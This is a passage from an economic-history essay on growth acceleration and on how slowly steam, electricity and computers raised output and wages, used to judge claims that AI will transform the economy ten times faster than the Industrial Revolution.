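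Hanson fitted the data both with a sum of four exponential curves and with three curves whose transitions could be sharp or gradual. He then estimated the next doubling time by dividing the latest one by the ratio between an earlier pair.

| Fit | Doubling times | Ratios between successive modes | Implied next doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four curves | 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years | 267, 15 and 3.9 | 3 weeks, 1 year or 4 years |
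| Three curves | 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years | 246 and 144 | 9 or 16 days |

The estimate of the next doubling time thus ranges from nine days to four years, a factor of about 150, although the two fits match the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent. The difference comes mostly from the mode with a 58-year doubling time, which Hanson himself finds hard to interpret. That mode seems to be there only because a simple sum of curves can't otherwise produce a gradual industrial transition. If we remove it and keep the other three doubling times unchanged, the ratios become 267 and 57, and the next doubling time becomes three weeks or three months.

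Hanson prefers the fit with three curves, which gives the shortest doubling times and underlies the most dramatic forecasts, but it has matched growth since 2000 poorly. Its 6.3-year mode has yet to appear in the world economy. Hanson wrote in 2000 that the transition to this mode was still under way and would reach its midpoint in 2020. His figures imply that world output should have doubled in about 13 years early this century, but by Roodman's data it took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

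Hanson's own forecasts have also changed considerably. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) put the economy's next doubling time at between one month and four years. In the final version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record weakly suggests a doubling time of days within the next century. His later post *Testing My Growth Model* forecasts that the economy will double every month or faster, after a change that takes less than five years.

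A faster growth mode does not have to arrive abruptly. In the fit with three curves, farming displaced hunting sharply because the two competed for land and labour. The industrial economy grew far faster than the farming economy but arrived much more gradually, because better farming freed workers for factories and factories improved farming. Hanson's ratios describe growth once a mode is established, so they don't measure how many years people had to adapt.

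### Ian Morris's index of social development

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford University, uses a broader measure than population or output. His 2010 book *Why the West Rules—For Now* scores Eastern and Western societies since the last ice age on energy use per person, the size of the largest city, information technology and the capacity to wage war. City size stands in for organisation, because a society has to be well organised to feed and govern a very large city. The highest level reached on each measure in 2000 earns 250 points. Tokyo, with nearly 27 million people, earns the 250 points for city size. Rome at its height, with about a million people, earns a little over 9, and early Uruk earns less than 1.

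On an ordinary graph, Morris's total scores stay near zero until about 1800 and then climb almost vertically. When he made each step up the vertical axis a tenfold increase, he saw a slow exponential rise going back thousands of years, and he argues that the rate of that rise has itself increased. There were also severe setbacks, such as in about 1200 BC, when many states around the eastern Mediterranean collapsed and took centuries to recover. Morris thinks societies recovered from such disasters partly because other regions had escaped them, so he fears a crash that hits every region.

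Morris extended the twentieth-century trend and projected scores above 5,000 by 2103, compared with about 900 for the West in 2000. He therefore dismisses the idea that people will go on living much as they do now but with better machines. He expects either catastrophe, most likely through nuclear war, or a change in what humans are. He sees machine intelligence as a new stage of evolution and doubts that people could control or even understand it, just as Neanderthals could not have understood the threat from *Homo sapiens*.

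This conclusion rests more on the analogy with evolution than on the index, which does not measure how intelligent machines might become. The steepness of the recent rise also depends on scoring decisions. About two-thirds of the West's gain during the twentieth century comes from weapons and information technology, and other scholars might reasonably have given these less weight.

### How reliable are the ancient figures?

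Population figures for the distant past are partly guesswork, which Garfinkel considers a central objection. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used series, as insisting that they didn't pull their numbers out of the sky, then adding, "Well, not often." Worse, the people who made the estimates may have based them partly on their own ideas about how populations grow.

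Whether population growth appears to have accelerated can depend on a single uncertain estimate. In Kremer's table, population grew from 170 million in AD 1 to 425 million in 1500, a factor of 2.5. At that pace it would have grown 450-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, but the table shows only a 42-fold increase, so growth seems to have sped up a great deal. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50 percent higher, the acceleration between the start of farming and 1500 would disappear, because population would have grown 64-fold in the 10,000 years before AD 1, while growth after AD 1 would correspond to a 30-fold increase over the same length of time.

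Kremer reasonably replies that random errors would work against his result. If a population estimate is too low, the growth that follows it will look too fast, so small populations will seem to grow quickly. He also found a similar pattern in three other sets of estimates. But the estimates could still share a bias, because several scholars can rely on the same thin evidence.

Errors in the ancient data cannot account for the modern surge, though. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been dramatically faster since the Industrial Revolution than in any earlier phase, but leaves open whether continuous acceleration or a new growth mode produced it. For the earlier record, it says only that growth was "probably" faster after farming began than before.

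### Could a single jump explain the pattern?

If growth was slow and roughly steady until the Industrial Revolution and then jumped, a smooth curve drawn through the whole period would still slope upwards. To test for this, Garfinkel fitted Roodman's kind of equation to population data up to 1700 only. His range for *B* ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, so the data are consistent with plain exponential growth. They are also consistent with considerable acceleration, since the top of the range is close to Roodman's 0.55.

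Roodman's own results support Garfinkel's view that growth jumped. He fitted his model to the years up to 1700 and simulated what might come next. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century broke with the earlier pattern. In his comment on Garfinkel's critique, Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, all of which may be in the past.

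Garfinkel finds it natural to think of separate eras. He suggests that human evolution may have driven much of the growth among foragers, while farmers grew in number by clearing land and improving crops and animals. Industrial societies then gained fossil fuels, mass education and organised research. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a long list of causes makes a sudden jump harder to explain, since growth would look smooth unless they all changed at about the same time. Garfinkel answered that they do seem to have changed within the same few centuries and that some probably caused others, but he conceded that historians have not explained this well. He considers the two accounts about equally plausible.

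The choice between them may matter less for forecasting than it seems. Roodman points out that Hanson's growth modes also lead to an explosion if the pattern continues. After a mode with a doubling time of weeks, another might follow within days and double the economy in seconds. Christiano concludes more modestly from the record that growth has sometimes accelerated and might do so again. This is reason enough not to be confident that the future will resemble the recent past, but it isn't a basis for predicting when a change will come.

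### The slowdown since about 1970 and falling birth rates

Growth has not accelerated lately. World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. According to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, output per person in the most advanced economies has risen by about 2 percent a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, and recent growth may be slowing. Roodman's model also fits recent growth poorly. For output to become infinite in 2047, as the model projects, it would have to double within about nine years of 2019, less than half the time the previous doubling took.

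Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that this one could be a pause of a century or so. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, makes another argument that does not depend on any particular model. Even if nobody understands why growth sped up over history or why it has been steady since 1900, the earlier acceleration is a reason to give some probability to another. This argument does not show when that might happen, and a pause of a century would outlast most people's working lives.

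Falling birth rates break the loop that drives acceleration in Kremer's model. More ideas used to mean more food and therefore more people to have ideas, but at high incomes people have fewer children. Kremer anticipated this in the longer version of his model, where population cannot keep up once technology improves fast enough, so incomes rise, birth rates fall and population growth slows.

Future technological growth depends on whether ideas become harder to find. Kremer discusses a version of the model, proposed by Charles Jones, in which they do. The long-run growth rate of technology is then proportional to the growth rate of population. With Kremer's illustrative values, technology grows twice as fast as population, so 1 percent population growth supports 2 percent technological growth. If population stopped growing, technological growth would gradually fall toward zero. Societies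 can delay this slowdown by putting a larger share of their people into research, but that share cannot rise indefinitely.

Machines that did research could restart the loop, because extra output would then pay for more researchers without anyone having more children. It is less clear whether growth would explode. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such forecasts depend on a "knife-edge". Once machines do all the work, output depends only on the stock of machines and other capital, *K*, raised to some power *α*. If *α* is exactly one, growth is exponential. If it is above one, output reaches infinity at a finite date, and if it is even slightly below one, diminishing returns gradually slow growth. Nobody can yet measure *α* for a fully automated economy, because none exists.

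## How fast was the Industrial Revolution, and who paid for it?

The term Industrial Revolution usually refers to the change in the British economy between the 1760s and the 1830s. The change was gradual for those who lived through it, though it looks sudden on a graph of world output since prehistory. British output per worker rose by only about 25 percent between 1770 and 1830, according to *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). The steam engine, the period's best-known machine, contributed very little to that growth.

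### Steam power took a century and a half

Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a coal mine. It burned so much coal that it made sense mainly at pits, where coal was cheap. James Watt patented an engine that used far less coal in 1769, but water wheels remained competitive for decades. The table combines figures from Crafts (2003), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. The first cost is for a Newcomen engine at a mine, and the others are for a textile mill near cheap coal.

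| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.50 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.40 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | 160,000 | £20.40 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.00 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.00 (1910) |

Steam only drew level with water in 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent. To find out how much it added to the economy, Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker into two parts:

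growth of output per worker = *s* × (growth of capital per worker) + growth of total factor productivity

Here *s* is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The first part is the gain from giving each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity is the remaining growth, which economists usually attribute to better technology and organisation.

Crafts did the same calculation for stationary steam engines alone. Between 1870 and 1910, income from these engines was about 2.2 percent of national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. In constant prices, one horsepower also cost £3.90 a year less in 1910 than in 1870, which saved £37.7 million on the 9.7 million horsepower in use. That saving was 1.84 percent of national output, or about 0.05 points of growth a year over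 the four decades. Together, the two effects added 0.14 points a year.

With railways included, steam added 0.01 percentage points a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, 0.20 from 1830 to 1850, and 0.38 from 1850 to 1870. Its contribution then fell to 0.21. Later revisions raise the last two figures to 0.41 and 0.31 but don't change when the peak occurred. Railways supplied about two-thirds of the peak, which came 81 to 101 years after Watt's patent and about a century and a half after Newcomen's engine. The 2003 working paper puts the lag after Watt at about 80 years, while the published version, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), puts it at about 100.

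Much of the delay was technical. Watt's engines worked at low pressure, and high pressure needed much stronger boilers. Cornish tin mines, where coal was expensive, used high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century, but these were not economical in textile mills until the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s. Physicists did not explain why high pressure saved fuel until around 1850. The coal needed for a given amount of work fell from 30 pounds with a Newcomen engine to 12.5 with Watt's, 5 with high pressure and 2 by the early twentieth century. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming used hardly any.

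Growth accounting does not show how the economy would have grown without steam, and it misses benefits that spread beyond the users of engines, such as the advantages of locating factories close together. Crafts thinks these benefits were negligible before 1850. The major textile inventions, for instance, first ran on other kinds of power. He thinks the benefits were larger after 1850, so counting them would probably strengthen his finding that steam's effects came late.

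### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period of slow wage growth after him. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) compares estimates of output per worker with an index of real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by 12 percent, with no growth in real wages from 1800 to 1830. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent.

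By Allen's figures, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent in the late eighteenth century to about half by the mid-nineteenth, while the share of profits rose from 20 percent to over 40.

Allen's explanation is that technology advanced faster than the supply of capital grew. New machines made investment more profitable, and each new industrial job required housing and other construction in the growing towns. Employers could not easily substitute between workers and capital. Allen estimates that a 10 percent change in their relative cost changed the ratio in which the economy used them by only about 2 percent. Capital was therefore scarce, and its owners received most of the gains. Workers saved almost nothing, so investment could grow only as profits grew. By mid-century, investors had built up enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to keep pace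 with output.

Allen tested this with a model of the economy. He set it to match the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. When he removed population growth, the pause disappeared, because there were fewer new workers to equip. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial level, inequality did not rise, but neither did output. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food prices high until 1846. Allen suggests that these may have been incidental, since his model reproduces the pause without them, but they could still have made it worse.

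Historians do not agree on the size of the gap. Gregory Clark thinks that wages rose faster and output more slowly than Allen does, which would make workers the main winners. These are the competing estimates for 1780 to 1840, as Crafts reports them:

| Estimate | Rise, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, Allen's method with Crafts's correction | 39% |
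| Output per worker, newer national accounts | 38% |
| Real earnings, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real earnings, Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real earnings, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real earnings, Clark | 46.5% |

A large gap can thus disappear when a different series is used. Allen replies that Clark improved some parts of the price index and made others worse, and that a shorter pause remains even with Clark's data. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the two higher earnings series, but he disagrees with Allen about who gained.

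Crafts adjusts wages for prices in two ways. To judge how well workers lived, he divides their wages by the cost of what they bought, mainly food, rent and fuel. To judge their share of output, he divides the same wages by the prices of everything Britain produced, including exported cotton cloth, which was quickly getting cheaper. From 1770 to 1840, wages rose by only 27 percent on the first measure. On the second they rose by 40 percent, nearly as much as output per worker, which rose by 44 percent. Crafts estimates that labour's share of output was 61 percent in 1770 and 60 percent in 1860. Profits took a larger share, but at the expense of land rents.

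Crafts also points out that the population was growing at more than twice the rate that the earlier economy could have supported without falling wages. Going by past experience, this growth should have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. Instead, they rose by about 12 percent over those 50 years. That was good compared with what came before, but it amounted to only 0.2 percent a year, which few people would have noticed.

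### The handloom weavers

Averages can hide a collapse in one trade's pay. Spinning was the first part of cotton production to be mechanised, and cheap machine-spun yarn created a lot of work for hand weavers. Crafts gives their average weekly pay as 75 pence in 1770 and 276 pence in 1805 (at the old rate of 240 pence to the pound). By 1830 it had fallen 73 percent, back to 75 pence. Prices were higher in 1830 than in 1770, so the same pay bought less.

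The number of weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820, then fell to 43,000 by 1850. Tens of thousands of people therefore entered or stayed in the trade while its pay was collapsing.

Edmund Cartwright patented the first power loom in 1785. Handloom weavers' pay peaked in 1805 and their numbers peaked around 1820. By 1850 the trade had shrunk by more than four-fifths. Weavers had less warning than these dates suggest, because the early power looms worked badly and a weaver in 1805 had little reason to fear them. Contemporary estimates put the number of power looms in Britain at about 2,400 in 1813, 14,000 in 1820 and 100,000 in 1833.

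Weavers' pay first fell because there were too many weavers. Power looms were still rare, with about a hundred weavers for every one in 1813. Weaving plain cotton was easy to learn, and good wages during the boom had drawn too many people into the trade. More arrived when soldiers came home after 1815. Power looms then spread during the 1820s and ended any chance that pay would recover. Although they had been slow to catch on, they did much of their damage quickly, and to people whom an earlier machine had attracted to weaving.

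Other kinds of work grew at the same time. The number of lower-middle-class families, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families. Probably few middle-aged weavers got these jobs.

### How long did help take to arrive?

The state reacted fastest to attacks on machines. The Luddites began breaking stocking frames in Nottinghamshire in 1811, and within a year Parliament had made frame-breaking a capital crime. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties, and 17 men were hanged at York in January 1813.

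Children in Britain's cotton mills waited about sixty years for a law with professional inspectors to enforce it. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771 and staffed it largely with children. The first Factory Act, in 1802, limited the hours of pauper apprentices to twelve a day and required some teaching, but left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, who rarely did anything. An act of 1819 covered other children in cotton mills and was equally weak. The act of 1833 created the first professional inspectors, but only four for the whole country. It barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week, and required two hours of schooling a day.

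General schooling came later still. The state made its first grant for school buildings in 1833, set up local school boards in England and Wales in 1870, and made attendance compulsory up to the age of ten in 1880. Allen finds little increase in literacy or schooling during the Industrial Revolution itself.

The weavers asked for a legal minimum wage, but the House of Commons rejected the proposal in 1808. A royal commission investigated their distress from 1837 to 1841 and recommended nothing that would have restored their pay.

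| Problem and starting date | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-breaking, 1811 | Death penalty, 1812 | 1 year |
| Child labour in cotton mills, 1771 | First act, poorly enforced, 1802 | 31 years |
| Child labour in cotton mills, 1771 | Inspectors, 1833 | 62 years |
| Children at work instead of at school, 1771 | Compulsory schooling, 1880 | 109 years |
| Fall in weavers' pay, 1805 | Commission's report, 1841 | 36 years, without a remedy |

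The starting dates are debatable, because few children worked in mills in 1771. But even counting from 1802, when Parliament acknowledged the problem, it took another 31 years to appoint inspectors. Towns' sanitation, described earlier, was similarly slow to develop.

Parliament could act faster than these lags suggest. It took 62 years to protect the children who worked the machines, but only one year to protect the machines themselves. Mill owners had influence over Parliament, while almost no weavers could vote, and Manchester had no member of its own until 1832. The speed at which institutions adapted therefore depended heavily on who was being harmed, which qualifies the premise that they can adapt only at a limited rate.

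### Who resists, and who wins

Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* (2019) centres on this kind of politics. Frey distinguishes machines that replace workers from machines that make them more productive. In his account, people resist a technology when they expect to lose from it and see no decent alternative, even if it will make their grandchildren richer. Resistance therefore depends on how the losses fall in the early years, and political power determines whether it succeeds. For centuries European rulers and craft guilds blocked machines that threatened jobs. By 1800 the British government cared more about foreign competition and sided with the machines' owners. Frey thinks workers accepted twentieth-century technology much more readily because they shared in its benefits sooner.

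The cotton trade fits this well, since new machines both helped and harmed its workers. Hand spinners destroyed spinning machines in the 1760s and 1770s, but weavers, who profited from cheap yarn, had little reason to join them. When the power loom threatened the weavers, they turned to violence too, and in April 1826 crowds in Lancashire smashed about a thousand looms in a few days. Farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Captain Swing riots of 1830 to 1832. Crafts cites evidence that these machines had taken away the winter work many labourers lived on.

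Crafts also disputes Frey's use of the Industrial Revolution as a warning about AI. Frey relies on Allen's figures, which show output per worker growing by 46 percent and wages by 12 percent, a ratio of 3.8. Using newer data, Crafts gets a ratio of 1.6 for growth from 1770 to 1840. He therefore considers the Industrial Revolution a poor example of technology greatly raising productivity at the expense of labour's share of national income. This weakens the analogy with AI for the economy as a whole, but it barely affects Frey's account of resistance, because weavers who lost three-quarters of their pay had reason to resist whatever happened to labour's share.

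### Will AI be "ten times faster"?

The most quoted comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution comes from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. In 2025 he told The Guardian that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (reported in Crouse, 2025, *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*). In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he predicts an impact of "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". He repeated the comparison at an event at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

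Hassabis makes the comparison most clearly in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, which quotes him as expecting the change to unfold "over a decade instead of a century". He was referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In October 2026 he expected AGI in two to three years, according to a Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). On that forecast, the decade of change would run from about 2029 to 2039.

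Of the five measures of speed, Hassabis is using effects, and he is predicting future ones. He isn't claiming that language models have already spread or changed the economy ten times as fast as steam did. He cites no measurement in any of these statements, but his "century" matches the time from Watt's patent to steam's peak contribution.

An older version did rest on a calculation, but not one about language models. In 2015 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, wrote in *The four global forces breaking all the trends* that change was "happening ten times faster and at 300 times the scale" of the Industrial Revolution. It multiplied the two numbers to get 3,000 times the impact. The figures refer to four forces together, which IBTimes UK's *McKinsey* lists as globalisation, technology, ageing and urbanisation. The article also quotes a director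 of the institute, who gets the 300 by comparing 10 million people in the Industrial Revolution with three billion in today's emerging markets.

The "ten times" refers to how long countries took to double their output per person. Britain took 154 years, according to the institute's book, while a passage quoted by WorkingNation gives 53 years for the United States, 12 for China and 16 for India. China was about thirteen times as fast as Britain, and India almost ten. Like Hassabis's claim, this is about effects, but it measures how fast latecomers can catch up by using existing technology. Britain had to invent much of it first, so we can't use the comparison to predict how fast a new technology will change the countries that lead in it.

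Taken literally, Hassabis's claim implies astonishing growth. British output per worker rose by 64 percent between 1770 and 1860. Ten times that gain in a tenth of the time would mean a rise of 640 percent in nine years, or about 25 percent a year, when the most advanced economies have managed about 2 percent. He may have meant something looser by "10 times bigger". The claim about speed alone is easier to picture:

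| Interval in Britain | Actual length | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine to Watt's patent | 57 years | 5 years 8 months |
| Watt's patent to steam's peak contribution | 81 to 101 years | 8 to 10 years |
| Real wages at a standstill, by Allen's figures | 30 years | 3 years |
| First power-loom patent to the peak in weavers' pay | 20 years | 2 years |
| Weavers' pay from its peak back to the level of 1770 | 25 years | 2 years 6 months |
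| Loss of four-fifths of weavers' jobs | 30 years | 3 years |
| First cotton mill to factory inspectors | 62 years | 6 years 2 months |
| First cotton mill to compulsory schooling | 109 years | 10 years 11 months |

In some ways the compressed history would be easier on workers. Many people who started work in 1800 were old or dead before wages rose much, whereas almost anyone can outlive a three-year pause. But in Allen's account the pause ended only because investors had built enough houses, towns and machines, and they would have to build those ten times as fast too. If building took its usual time while technology advanced ten times as fast, the pause could last much longer.

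The same applies to the public response. If everything sped up tenfold, inspectors would still arrive long after the mills, but children would wait six years for them instead of 62. If only the technology sped up, the response would fall further behind. A weaver who was 20 when pay peaked in 1805 was 45 when it reached its lowest point. With technology moving ten times as fast, he would have been 22, and the royal commission, which took four years to report, would still have been hearing evidence.

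## Why did electricity and computers take decades to raise output?

Electricity took decades to raise output in American factories, as steam had in Britain, but historians know much more about what happened inside the American factories during those decades. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, gave the best-known explanation in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that manufacturers gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around it, and that many had good reasons to delay the redesign.

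### From one engine to a motor for every machine

Edison began selling electricity from his New York power station in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machines a year later. Most factories then had a single steam engine or water wheel. Warren Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Every shaft turned all day, even when most machines were idle. If the engine broke down, the whole factory could stop.

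Electric motors changed this arrangement in three stages:

1. Line shaft drive: the owner replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In a textile mill at Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
2. Group drive: from the early 1890s, some owners divided their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady had 43 motors in perhaps 40 workshops. One workshop could now run overtime while the others stood still.
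3. Unit drive: each machine got its own motor, and the shafts disappeared. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work and use overhead cranes anywhere. The United States Government Printing Office fitted in 40 more presses without enlarging its building.

These stages overlapped for decades. In the 1890s, most engineers advised against unit drive for all but the largest machines. By 1904 most expected it to take over for nearly all large tools, but group drive still had defenders in 1926. A shoe factory in Maine kept its motor-driven line shafts until 1962.

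Fuel savings alone gave factory owners little reason to hurry. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 percent. Reorganisation was worth far more. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Many of these reports came from satisfied customers and enthusiastic engineers, so the typical gain was probably smaller, but even a 5 percent gain would have been worth several times the fuel savings. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have chosen electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

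### Why did factory owners wait?

David argues that a factory with a good steam engine and sound shafts still made money, so its owner had little reason to scrap the equipment early. Redesign made most sense in a new building, and owners built these only occasionally. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that owners may also have found it hard to imagine how much would have to change. Workers with their own motors had more freedom in how they worked, so recruitment, training and pay had to change too.

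Unit drive was also expensive to install because it often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity for the same machines. Each machine had its own motor, which had to handle that machine's maximum load. A motor shared by several machines only had to handle their average load, since they rarely all ran at full power together.

Factories could not always buy electricity easily. Between 1899 and 1909, manufacturers generated the power for about 60 to 70 percent of factory motor capacity themselves. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, attributes the delay there partly to the need for better power transmission and financial markets. It puts more weight than David does on obstacles outside the factory. This difference matters for language models because their users already have the internet but may still have to reorganise.

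### The surge of the 1920s

The table shows each power source's share of total capacity for driving machines in American factories, and how output per hour of work changed. The shares come from Devine's horsepower figures in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*. A motor counts as electric even if a steam engine generated its electricity. The small remainder is mostly petrol and other internal combustion engines.

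| Year | Steam | Water | Electric motors | Output per hour (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | 21% | under 1% | 127 |
| 1899 | 81% | 13% | 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 65% | 7% | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 41% | 3% | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 18% | 1% | 78% | 322 |

Manufacturing output per hour rose by 12 to 15 percent in each of the three decades before 1919, then by 72 percent between 1919 and 1929. Manufacturers produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919, with 5 percent fewer hours of work. This faster growth began about 37 years after Edison's power station opened, and by then electric motors already supplied half of all factory power.

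David calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright, in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, reject a purely technological explanation and also point to changes in the labour market, new management methods and the economic conditions of the 1920s. New laws had restricted immigration from Europe, which made workers more expensive and gave employers more reason to use them well.

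Some of the largest gains came from coordinating whole businesses, and electric motors alone could not have produced them. In the early 1920s Ford ran its own mines, ships and railways. Within five years it cut the time needed to turn iron ore in the ground into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4, and it reduced its stocks of materials and goods by over $200 million.

Still, the North Carolina study supports the view that electricity itself raised productivity and output, since both rose at manufacturers that electrified compared with those that didn't. Their workers earned more on average, but skilled workers gained most, and labour's share of income fell.

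### Computers and the Solow paradox

David wrote about electricity because computers seemed to present the same puzzle. Robert Solow wrote in a July 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by almost 3 percent a year in the quarter-century after the Second World War, but by only about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, while firms bought more and more computers. David pointed out that someone in 1900 could have made Solow's remark about dynamos, the machines that generate electricity.

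Economists proposed several explanations of this Solow paradox:

- Mismeasurement: the statistics miss many of the benefits. Cash machines, for example, save bank customers time, but that time does not count as output. This can explain a slowdown only if the statistics missed more after 1973 than before.
- Mistaken expectations: computers were less useful than their buyers hoped, or firms spent too much on them.
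- Small numbers: computers were still a tiny part of the economy. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 1994 that they made up about 2 percent of the capital stock. If computers earn 1 percent of national income and their number grows by 20 percent a year, they add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.
- Delay: firms needed time to learn and reorganise, as they had with electricity.

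In a later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, David argued that mismeasurement, mistaken expectations and delay are compatible explanations, because a new general-purpose technology is likely to produce all three.

Productivity growth then picked up, and output per hour grew by almost 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004. Oliner and Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using computers and related equipment. Robert Gordon, an economist who doubted that computers were comparable to electricity, replied that most of the improvement outside the manufacture of computers and other durable goods came from the economic boom. His argument became harder to defend when productivity kept growing quickly through the recession of 2001.

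David had predicted before the surge that the gains would arrive late, which supports his explanation. But the surge would also have happened if computers had simply become numerous enough to matter, without any reorganisation. Evidence from individual firms better distinguishes these explanations. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American companies from 1987 to 1994. They found that computers added about as much to output as their cost would suggest over one year, but up to five times as much over five to seven years. Slow reorganisation would explain why the same investment added more to output after several years, whereas a simple shortage of computers would not.

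The computer surge was also short. After about 2004, productivity growth fell back to roughly its earlier rate.

### The productivity J-curve

Complementary investment can also distort productivity figures, as Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). National statistics count a firm's new factory as investment, but when its employees spend months redesigning their work, the statistics mostly record their wages as a cost and leave out what they have created.

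Suppose a company has 100 employees, who each produce one unit a year. It adopts a new technology and asks ten of them to spend three years redesigning the work and training the others before returning to production. The company has invested 30 units of work. If this investment returns 20 percent a year, the company gains six extra units a year.

| Year | Units produced for sale | Unmeasured investment | Measured output per employee | Output per employee with the investment included |
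|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 to 3 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 4 onwards | 106 | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent and later jumps by almost 18 percent, but both changes are misleading. The company was no less productive in the first three years, because it was also making something that the statistics did not count. The six extra units that come later are the return on that earlier work rather than a free gain, and the company needs five years to earn back the 30 units it gave up. On a graph, the dip followed by a rise looks a little like the letter J.

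Across an economy, firms start and finish such projects at different times, so the dip may appear only as slower growth. Measured productivity growth is too low while unmeasured investment is growing quickly, and too high later, when firms are mostly benefiting from what they built. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures by the end of 2017, after including the unmeasured investment accompanying computers and software.

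They could not observe that investment directly, so they inferred it from the stock market, where investors paid more for companies with a lot of computers than the equipment alone was worth. If investors were too optimistic, the estimate is too high. A dip in productivity is also not evidence that a later rise is coming, because the first three years in the example would have looked the same if the redesign had failed.

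Electrification does not show a clear J-curve either. Output per hour in American factories kept rising slowly before 1919. Output per unit of capital came closer to a J-curve, falling by half between 1879 and 1919 and then recovering, but well over half of that fall had happened by 1899, when electric motors still supplied only 5 percent of factory power.

### How long do inventions take to reach a country?

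Electricity and computers in the United States are only two cases. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. A 2008 working version put the average at 47 years.

Records of the first telephone or tractor in each country are often missing, so economists estimate the adoption lag from the way use grows afterwards. *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* illustrates the idea with telephone calls in six countries, from the United States to Burkina Faso. The countries' curves look roughly like copies of a single curve, moved sideways and up or down. The sideways shift gives the adoption lag, and the vertical shift shows how intensively the country uses the technology. A simplified version of the equation is

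log of use in year *t* = *a* + *bt* + *c* × ln(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

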